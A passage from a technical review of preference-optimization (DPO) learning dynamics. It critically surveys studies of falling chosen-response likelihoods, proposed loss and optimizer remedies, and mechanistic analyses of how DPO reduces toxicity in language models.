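Ren and Sutherland tested the theory on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, and repeated the experiments with UltraFeedback. Every 25 updates, they measured the average log-probabilities of the tracked responses for 500 of the training prompts.

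Nine of the 14 tracked responses were plausible answers: the chosen and rejected responses, three paraphrases of each, and the original model's answer. Three were fluent but irrelevant, such as the chosen response to a different prompt. The other two were sentences with their words in random order.

During SFT, the chosen response kept becoming more likely. Its paraphrases became slightly more likely, then less likely, while scrambled sentences became less likely throughout. According to Ren and Sutherland, the paraphrases gain probability early on because they resemble the chosen response, but as the loss signal shrinks, the chosen response's growing share of the probability leaves less for them.

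During DPO, the probabilities of the responses fell at different rates, which mostly match the theory. The chosen response lost probability more slowly than its paraphrases did, and the rejected response lost it faster than its paraphrases did. Paraphrases of the chosen response also lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one, although neither kind was in the training data. The preference signal therefore spread to similar responses, on top of a general decline in probability.

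To find where the lost probability went, the researchers added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. By comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from about −130 to −90.

This is good evidence that next-token predictions became much more concentrated. It doesn't show which responses the model would write, because the model predicted each top token from the preceding text of the chosen response, not from the earlier top tokens. The top tokens may not form a sentence when joined together. The top-token total rose while the chosen response's log-probability fell, so the gap between them must come from positions where the chosen token was not the most likely one.

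The decline during DPO was also faster after longer SFT. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to squeezing, since SFT concentrates the model's predictions and makes the rejected responses less likely. The KL argument from the previous section predicts a similar pattern, because the probability of the chosen responses has less room to rise when the reference model already fits them well. The result supports squeezing but doesn't rule out the KL argument.

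They also suggest that squeezing explains why models sometimes repeat the same phrase after DPO, since more concentrated predictions make loops more likely. This is plausible, but they did not test the link directly.

### Training on rejected responses first

If squeezing is worst when rejected responses are unlikely, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, followed by ordinary DPO. Many rejected responses are reasonable answers that lost a comparison, so teaching them to the model first is less strange than it seems.

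The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B and 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs. One version of the model had two epochs (passes through the data) of SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, and the other had two epochs on only the chosen ones. Two judge models compared the two versions' answers to 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the first version's win rates against the second.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
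|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on rejected responses made the model slightly worse before DPO but better after it. During DPO, the top-token total rose less and the probabilities of the other tracked responses fell more slowly, as the theory predicts.

However, the modified version trained on twice as many responses during SFT, so extra training could account for some of the gain. The judges also disagreed considerably about the size of the gain. The researchers excluded degenerate answers, such as repeated phrases, from the comparison. They say these were less common with the modified version, so the win rates may understate its benefit.

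*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) later tested the same remedy on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH, with less favorable results. The extra SFT did not stop the chosen responses from losing probability. Their average log-probability fell by 12.2 with it and by 11.9 without it. It did reduce the loss for unrelated responses, whose log-probability fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, also include rejected responses in SFT, for models that handle both images and text. They say they want to keep these responses from becoming too unlikely, but their printed formula penalizes rejected responses that are too *likely*. Taken literally, the formula would have the opposite effect, so their results are not a clear test of this remedy.

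### The 3D-Properties study

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) gives a different account, in which probability disperses to responses outside the preference data. The three Ds in the title are a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation of training into suppressing rejected responses, and this dispersion.

Their theory compares how strongly the loss depends on the two responses' probabilities. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, then

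$$\frac{\partial L / \partial \pi_l}{\partial L / \partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected response 0.001, the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected probability is 100 times as large in magnitude as the derivative with respect to the chosen one. As the rejected probability $\pi_l$ approaches zero with β below 1, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit and the one for the chosen response approaches zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually loses its ability to raise the chosen response's probability.

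The imbalance comes largely from measuring raw probabilities. The derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal in size, and both shrink as the margin grows. In the paper's appendix, the token-level gradients for the two responses are also on the same scale. The softmax does have a milder asymmetry. Lowering a token with a probability of 0.01 moves its logit by 0.99 units, while raising a token with a probability of 0.70 moves its logit by only 0.30.

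To observe dispersion, Yan and colleagues built a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the preference data. The chosen and rejected responses each began with a probability of 0.12. During training, the chosen responses became more likely and then less likely, while the two unseen responses gained probability.

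They also simulated off-policy data by starting the relevant responses at 0.02 instead of 0.12. Dispersion was mildest when both chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12. But because the starting probabilities must sum to one, starting all eight chosen and rejected responses at 0.02 leaves the two unseen responses at an average of 0.42, making them by far the most likely. Probability that moves to the unseen responses is then also moving to the most likely ones, as the squeezing effect predicts.

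The researchers then tried the four combinations of data on Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters, using math problems. For on-policy data, the 33B model wrote eight answers to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the rejected ones came from a weaker Qwen model. The table shows how training changed the 33B model's average log-probability per token, and how often the model got both the answer and the reasoning right on test problems.

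| Source of chosen / rejected | Change for chosen | Change for rejected | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| Own / own | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Dataset / own | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| Own / Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6% | 80.2% |

The chosen responses became less likely in the fully on-policy run and more likely in the other three. The fully on-policy run also had the best scores, though it tied on SuperCLUE-Math. The 13B model had the same pattern of rises and falls. These results don't fit the prediction that chosen responses decline along with rejected ones, particularly with off-policy data. They fit the KL argument better, since the dataset's solutions started out unlikely and had the most room to rise.

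The evidence that on-policy data improves accuracy is also mixed. With about 2,000 MATH test problems, differences of one or two points between the 33B runs could be chance. The 13B model's "own" responses came from the 33B model, which Yan and colleagues justify by the two models' similar training. Training on those responses raised the 13B model's MATH score from 6.0% to 7.9%, while the other three runs lowered it to between 3.2% and 4.8%. The paper's combined averages weight the two test sets differently for the two models, so the separate scores are safer to compare.

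### Do the explanations conflict?

The claims that probability moves to the model's most likely output and that it moves to unseen responses are compatible. If both responses in a pair become less likely, the probability they lose must go to responses outside the pair. Squeezing is the more specific claim that the model's most likely tokens gain probability. A response made of those tokens can easily be absent from the dataset, so both claims can describe the same update.

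The embedding account from the previous section and squeezing can predict different changes for the same token. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", "No" was already the most likely token. Squeezing alone would have raised it further, but "Yes" gained at first and "No" fell. However, both responses were single words following the same prompt, and in that case the side effects that cause squeezing cancel.

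The mathematics of the hidden embedding connects the two accounts. With the unembeddings fixed, lowering a rejected token on its own moves the hidden embedding in the direction

$$\bar W - W_l$$

where $\bar W$ is again the average unembedding, weighted by probability. If one token dominates, $\bar W$ is close to that token's unembedding, so the step tends to favor it and tokens with similar unembeddings. When the chosen and rejected tokens share a context, the two $\bar W$ terms cancel and leave $W_w - W_l$, the direction in Razin and colleagues' analysis. This suggests that the difference between the two tokens' embeddings matters most where the responses split, and that squeezing matters more afterward.

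Ren and Sutherland say that the two analyses don't contradict each other, but that how they interact needs more study. Neither paper separates the effects position by position in a full training run.

### What has been measured in real models

Measurements in language models cover only small parts of the distribution: the top-token totals, the responses Ren and Sutherland tracked, and the next-token probabilities in Razin and colleagues' single-prompt experiments. A real model has far too many possible responses to add up, so only Yan and colleagues have directly measured the total probability of all unseen responses, in their ten-response network.

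Mouiche and Bahi (2026) found the same overall pattern in one small model, Pythia-410M, trained with ordinary DPO on Anthropic-HH. The top-token measure rose by 5.9, while the log-probabilities of chosen, rejected and unrelated responses fell by 11.9, 26.4 and 27.6, respectively. The log-probability of unrelated responses therefore fell slightly more than that of rejected responses, which training was supposed to discourage.

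The effect varied widely between models. On the same dataset, chosen responses fell by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that model size alone doesn't determine how much squeezing occurs. But the LLaMA result is weak evidence that a model can avoid squeezing. Its rejected responses fell by only 0.88, so the margin barely grew, and the model may have learned little from the preference data.

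Sampling from the trained model would be a more direct way to find the missing probability. On average, the sampled responses have a higher log-probability under the trained model than under the reference model, because the average difference is the KL divergence from the reference model, which is positive whenever the two models differ. Reading these responses would show what kind of text gained probability. The studies of squeezing and dispersion mostly scored fixed sets of responses instead, so they show where probability was lost better than where it went.

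## Do changes to the loss stop the fall, and do they improve the model?

Several modified losses and one modified optimizer keep the probability of chosen responses higher than ordinary DPO does. They have this effect more consistently than they improve the model's answers. The two outcomes need separate measurements because a model can give the dataset's responses a high probability without writing better responses of its own.

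Most of the remedies change the balance between the two pushes in a DPO step. Let $a$ be the strength of the upward push on the chosen response and $b$ the strength of the downward push on the rejected one. With the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ from before, a small step changes the chosen log-probability at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\ell_\theta(y_w)}{dt} = a\,\|g_w\|^2 - b\; g_w \cdot g_l$$

The chosen response becomes less likely when $g_w \cdot g_l / \|g_w\|^2$ is greater than $a/b$, the strength of the upward push relative to the downward one. In DPO, $a/b$ is always 1. In the earlier example with $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the first quantity is 2, so the upward push would have to be at least twice as strong as the downward one to prevent a fall.

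### A stronger upward push or a bounded downward one

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term for the chosen response, with a weight α:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\ell_\theta(y_w)$$

This adds α to the upward push and doesn't change the downward push. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, $a/b$ is 21 at the start of training and about 85 at a margin of 20. The ratio grows because the DPO part of the gradient shrinks and the SFT part doesn't. Late in training, the method is close to plain SFT on the chosen responses.

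DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0, -\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big)$$

While the penalty applies, $a/b$ is $1 + \lambda$. Once the chosen response returns to its starting probability, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss again.

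Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, limit the downward push instead. Their method, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = q\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-q)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With $q = 0.5$, the downward push starts at half the strength of the upward one. Once the rejected response is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, the downward push is about 9% as strong as the upward one. Making the rejected response even less likely barely lowers the loss, because the mixture can't go below $(1-q)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$.

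This limit also protects the chosen response. For a single pair, the loss stays at or below its starting value only if

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x)} \ge \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

It follows that $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ is at least $(1-q)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, so with $q = 0.5$ the chosen response keeps at least half its reference probability. The guarantee doesn't extend to a whole dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

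Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs with each method. DPO made both chosen and rejected responses less likely. DPO with an added SFT term, DPO-Positive and BDPO all made the chosen responses more likely. The SFT term pushed their probability toward 100% and moved the model far from the reference, whereas DPO-Positive and BDPO kept it close. In a toy problem with four responses per prompt, DPO-Positive still let some unseen responses gain probability, although the chosen ones didn't lose any.

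They measured answer quality in separate, more ordinary runs. They trained on UltraFeedback before testing on IFEval, and on UltraInteract, another preference dataset, before testing on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. The table gives scores in percent.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
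| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO came first in every column, but the evidence is weak. Each result comes from a single training run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a score near 73% has a standard error of about two points. DPO-Positive and DPO with the SFT term each scored below plain DPO in one column. When the researchers varied $q$, they gave DPO the same settings as BDPO, so DPO might have done better with settings tuned for it.

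### Scaling down the rejected term

DPO-Shift, the method that Yang and colleagues tested on UltraFeedback, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - s\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The ratio $a/b$ is $1/s$, so $s = 0.5$ makes the upward push twice as strong as the downward one. After one small step from the same weights, the chosen log-probability is provably higher than with DPO, by an amount proportional to $(1-s)\,g_w \cdot g_l$. The improvement therefore depends on $g_w \cdot g_l$, the same gradient overlap that causes the fall.

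Lower values of $s$ kept the chosen responses more likely on held-out data, but the model then ranked fewer pairs correctly by implicit reward. The scores below come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. A judge model, here GPT-4o, rates the answers from 1 to 10.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| $s$ = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $s$ = 0.75 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
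| $s$ = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $s$ = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO ($s$ = 1) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

The setting that protects chosen responses most, $s = 0.5$, scored lower than everything except SFT alone. The researchers tried 16 settings, including schedules that changed $s$ during training. Seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen, so comparing the best of the 16 with a single DPO run favors DPO-Shift. DPO-Shift did better in a direct comparison of answers, but the judge saw the dataset's chosen answer and was told to reward closeness to it, which favors any method that keeps chosen responses likely.

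The opposite change was much worse. With $s = 1.05$, which makes the downward push slightly stronger than the upward one, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

*ACPO* adjusts $s$ during training for models that handle both images and text. It lowers $s$ once the difference in implicit reward passes a target of 0.1 per token, counting the tokens of both responses. On InternVL3-14B, DPO's average chosen reward ended near +2 and ACPO's near +10. The final differences between chosen and rejected rewards were similar, at about 27 and 30. DPO's chosen responses had lost much of their early gain, but their positive average reward means they were still more likely on average than under the reference model.

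DPO also damaged the model here, lowering its POPE score from 88.5 to 86.9. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image. ACPO raised the score to 89.2, and DPO-Shift with $s = 0.95$ raised it to 89.0. On the 8-billion-parameter version, DPO-Shift scored 86.9, no better than DPO, while ACPO scored 89.3. ACPO and DPO-Shift are more similar than one would expect from these scores. At a reward difference of 30, a pair with more than 300 tokens in total is still below ACPO's target, so $s$ stays at its upper limit of 0.95, the same value as in DPO-Shift. The roughly 320,000 training pairs are proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment.

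### A different divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence in the RLHF objective belongs to a family called f-divergences:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives KL divergence. For other suitable choices of $f$, the same derivation gives a DPO-like loss with implicit reward $\beta f'(t)$. Here $t$ is the probability the policy assigns to a response divided by the probability the reference model assigns to it.

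*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* links the choice of $f$ to falling probabilities. Because the DPO loss contains only responses from the dataset, it can also be derived from an objective whose penalty covers only those responses. This second objective does not penalize moving probability to unseen responses. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those in the dataset, the best policy for this objective gives every dataset response at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c$ is the value of $t$ that minimizes $f(t)$.

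For KL divergence, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37, so the log-probability must fall by at least 1 under the second objective. This bound is too small to explain the average falls of about 50 that Razin and colleagues measured.

The paper proposes $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is smallest at $t = 1$, so the argument no longer predicts a fall. The resulting loss, called SquaredPO, has the implicit reward

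$$\hat r = \frac{\beta}{t}\,\log t$$

This is DPO with β divided by $t$, so the effective β rises as a response becomes less likely. Avoiding displacement under the second objective requires a minimum at 1 or above, but the paper doesn't show that this is enough.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with chosen and rejected summaries. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. On average, the chosen summaries became less likely under both SquaredPO and DPO, but the drop was far smaller under SquaredPO.

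The declines under DPO were also persistent. Of the chosen training responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% fell again in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. DPO's declines were much less persistent when the researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. Of the responses whose probability dropped in DPO's first epoch, 93.7% dropped again in the second, but only 35.6% dropped in all three later epochs.

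GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the original model on 512 validation posts. The table gives the trained models' win rates, including those of χPO, an earlier variant that adds a second term to the KL divergence.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the later collapse, but it hardly improved on the original model at any point. The highest win rate in the table was DPO's after one epoch, though the margin could be chance. After that epoch, the two methods also scored almost the same on general benchmarks (7.924 for SquaredPO and 7.925 for DPO on MT-Bench). In this experiment, stopping DPO after one epoch would have worked as well as changing the loss.

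Both methods used β = 0.01, a standard choice for DPO, and the researchers say they didn't tune SquaredPO. But the same β has very different effects in the two losses. Suppose the chosen response's probability hasn't changed and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −6. DPO's weight on the pair is still 0.49, close to its starting value of 0.5. SquaredPO's implicit reward for the rejected response is −24, and its weight on the pair is about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, so training on that pair has practically stopped. DPO with a larger β would also stop sooner and would be a fairer baseline for a four-epoch run.

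### Sharpness-aware optimization

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change the optimizer. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes each gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher, then applies the update to the current weights. It favors solutions where small changes to the weights don't raise the loss much. The researchers shift only the output layer $W$, which adds 2–3% to training time:

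$$L_{\text{DPO}}\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_W L_{\text{DPO}}}{\|\nabla_W L_{\text{DPO}}\|},\; \theta\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the other weights, and ρ sets the size of the shift.

The shift raises the loss. For a simple pair, it makes the rejected response slightly more likely and the chosen one slightly less likely. At the shifted weights, the gradient is a little weaker for the rejected response and a little stronger for the chosen one. Pushing down a more likely token also causes less squeezing. The formal analysis, which uses the same simplified setting as Ren and Sutherland's (a softmax classifier with fixed features), shows that the shift slows the growth of the most likely wrong class.

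In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the probability of chosen responses, slowed the fall in the probability of rejected ones, and kept the model's most likely response from becoming more likely. The answers also improved in most tests. GPT-5 mini judged Pythia's answers against those of the SFT model and against the dataset's chosen responses. GPT-4.1 judged Mistral-7B's answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

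| Test | DPO | DPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, against SFT | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, against chosen responses | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, against SFT | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, against chosen responses | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-7B on Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 23.1% |

Tuning may explain some of these gains. Luo and colleagues kept DPO at its recommended settings but tried three values of ρ for their own method. The Pythia results come from the best of the three. With either of the other two values, their method scored below DPO on Anthropic-HH when compared with the SFT model, and on TL;DR when compared with the chosen summaries.

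They also repeated the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues on Gemma-2B-IT. On the training prompts, the refusal rate was 80.5% before training, 77.0% after DPO and 81.4% after DPO with SAM. Combining SAM with CHES filtering raised it to 93.2%. On the test prompts, the rate was 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with SAM. These percentages fit a test set of 65 prompts, in which case the difference would be only three refusals.

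### What the downward push contributes

The DPO-Shift scores get worse at low values of $s$, where the downward push is weakest, which suggests that the push does some good as well as damage. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) offer a possible reason in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They split the DPO gradient into its upward and downward parts and measured what each contributes over a whole run.

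They had the fully trained model answer a set of new prompts. Then they went back to earlier checkpoints and computed the dot product of the gradient of the SFT loss on those answers and the gradient of one half of the DPO loss. A positive value means that a small gradient step on that half of the loss would make the final answers more likely. This measures progress toward the final model's answers, so it doesn't show whether those answers are good.

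They applied this to Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, both trained on UltraFeedback. On new UltraFeedback prompts, the upward half accounted for most of Pythia's movement toward its final answers, and the downward half had no clear tendency to move it toward them. On prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF, the upward half moved Pythia toward its final answers early in training, while the downward half moved it away. Later in training, the downward half moved it toward those answers and the upward half moved it away. In Qwen, too, the downward half consistently moved the model toward its final answers only later in training. The downward half may therefore matter most for prompts unlike the training data.

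Wang and colleagues tested whether a half that moves the model away from its final answers is harmful. They removed the downward half early in training and, in a separate run, the upward half late in training. Both changes lowered the model's win rate, so Wang and colleagues conclude that each half usefully restrains the other. This is better evidence than the gradient scores because it comes from the answers of models trained without the half in question.

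The next experiment started with more weight on the upward half and gradually shifted it to the downward half. This schedule raised win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval for Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B, averaged over three training seeds. It weakens the same halves at the same stages as the harmful removals, so its timing and strength must matter. It also adds two settings to tune. Still, because the schedule ends by emphasizing the downward push, its success is hard to reconcile with the view that this push is simply a defect.

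### Is the fall a cause or a symptom?

A moderate fall in the probability of chosen responses looks more like a symptom, and often a harmless one, than a cause of poor answers. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, DPO raised Llama 3-8B's MT-Bench score from 5.64 to 6.51 even though the average log-probability of the chosen test responses fell.

In the same experiments, DPO-Shift with $s = 0.95$ gave the tokens of the chosen test responses a geometric mean probability of 0.22, compared with 0.05 after DPO. This difference is very large over a whole response, but the DPO-Shift model scored slightly lower than the DPO model on MT-Bench, at 6.44. The refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues showed a similar mismatch between probability and performance in a comparison of filtered training with an added SFT term.

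Large falls in the probability of chosen responses accompany damage in some runs, such as the later epochs on TL;DR. But the fall may not cause the damage, because moving too far from the reference model can both make the chosen responses less probable and make the model's answers worse. SquaredPO and BDPO limit this movement as well as the fall, so their results can't show which one causes the damage. A better test would compare models with the same KL divergence from the reference but different probabilities for the chosen responses. None of these studies reports this comparison.

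Training settings also affect how much harm comes with displacement. DPO cut Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts by 25.7 percentage points at the high learning rate Razin and colleagues chose, but by 3.5 points when Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment.

The main exception is a prompt with only one or two acceptable answers, where the lost probability usually goes to wrong ones.

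## What changes in the model's weights and behavior?

DPO usually changes each weight very little, but together the changes can greatly alter the model's behavior. Researchers have traced this process most closely for toxic language, which software can score automatically.

### Toxic features that stay in the network

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to it, and the final version is the hidden embedding that produces the logits. Part of what each layer adds comes from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of several thousand neurons. If $u$ is the residual stream, the block adds

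$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot u)$$

where $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The key vector $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ activates, the activation $m_i$ measures how strongly it does so, and the value vector $v_i$ is what it adds. Each value vector makes some tokens more likely, so researchers can list the words that a neuron promotes.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a linear probe, a single vector whose dot product with the residual stream indicates whether a text is toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The value vectors most similar to it promoted curse words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's residual stream lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199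 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" describes DPO training on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The chosen continuation was the model's ordinary output, and the rejected one was generated by steering the model toward toxicity with a probe trained to detect toxic text. DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, but it hardly changed the value vectors that promote toxic text. These vectors were activated less because the residual stream had shifted slightly and no longer matched the key vectors that trigger them as well.

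The shift came from tiny changes to the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons were inactive on the test prompts, but an inactive neuron in GPT-2 still has a slightly negative activation, so each one added a small negative multiple of its changed value vector.

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic features without removing them. To test this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10 in the DPO model. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, with no loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. This is good evidence that the model could still produce toxic text after DPO, but weaker evidence of how DPO suppressed it, because a tenfold amplification might overwhelm a mechanism that doesn't involve these neurons.

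### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using activation patching. In each pre-DPO model, they set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO. If lower activation of toxic neurons explains the effect, patching them should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier, so they are not comparable with those above.

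| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | All helpful neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons most aligned with the probe account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma.

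The last column covers every neuron whose contribution to the toxic direction fell during DPO, which is 52–58% of all MLP neurons. Yang and colleagues divide these neurons into four groups by whether the value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. The groups cover every possible combination, so the division excludes none of these neurons. Patching all four groups leaves out the neurons whose contribution rose, which is probably why it sometimes lowers toxicity more than DPO does. The result shows that the effect is spread across many neurons, but it doesn't show that the four groups are separate mechanisms.

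The researchers also edited activations without using any information from the DPO model. They changed about 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. Llama's toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, although the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well. Many tiny shifts can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

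In all four models, the value vectors were nearly identical before and after DPO. Yang and colleagues' results thus support the claim that toxic features remain in the network, but they are evidence against the claim that lower activation of those features accounts for most of the change.

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a more concentrated effect when they studied safety in general. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between an SFT model and the same model after DPO. They then copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, 3–6% of the total, from the DPO model into the SFT model at every token. On BeaverTails, a benchmark of prompts that invite harmful answers, this reproduced 102% of DPO's safety improvement for Llama 2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. Copying the activations of 20,000 random neurons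 had no effect.

These results are compatible with the toxicity findings, since 20,000 neurons is almost 80 times as many as 256. Chen and colleagues' setup also made the effect more likely to look concentrated, because they selected the neurons that DPO had changed most. Their version of DPO also trained only a scaling factor for each MLP activation, so the whole effect had to pass through the MLPs.

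### One direction or many?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, propose a much simpler account, in which DPO adds roughly the same vector to the hidden embedding for every prompt. They start from a comparison of two tokens at the same position, which moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w - W_l$. But this direction depends on the pair of tokens, so it doesn't imply a common shift. *MetaSteer* (2026) accordingly restricts the result to a fixed pair of candidate tokens.

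Raina and colleagues measured how DPO changed the final hidden embedding of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on many prompts, then averaged the changes. Most of the individual changes had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the average from the DPO model's embeddings nearly restored its earlier behavior.

The second result adds little to the first, because if DPO moves every embedding by nearly the same vector, subtracting that vector must roughly restore the original. Other kinds of fine-tuning might also produce a common shift, so it would be useful to repeat the measurement on an SFT model or on one trained with random labels. The paper's conclusion that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe" goes well beyond what these measurements can show.

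There is also some evidence against a single direction. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anatomy of Alignment* that a fixed steering vector lowered a preference loss less than an adapter whose vector depended on the context. They used SimPO, a relative of DPO, so this isn't a direct test of DPO.

### Why the size and rank of an update need a control

Another way to study fine-tuning is to examine the update, the difference between a weight matrix after training and before it. Its size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and its rank is the number of linearly independent columns. A small or low-rank update does not necessarily mean that training made only a shallow adjustment.

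Altaf (October 2026) tested whether such figures depend on the preferences at all in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. One run trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. A control run used the same pairs and number of steps, but with the chosen and rejected labels swapped in a random half of the pairs, which left no net preference to learn.

One of Altaf's measures is stable rank, which is the update's total energy (the sum of its squared singular values) divided by the energy in its strongest direction. If three directions hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the energy, the rank is 3 but the stable rank is 2. The table shows stable rank as a fraction of its maximum, along with the share of about 190 held-out pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly.

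| Run | Update size | Stable rank | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.37 | 0.053 | 65% |
| DPO, second seed | 1.37 | 0.054 | 74% |
| DPO, half the labels swapped | 1.37 | 0.055 | 51% |

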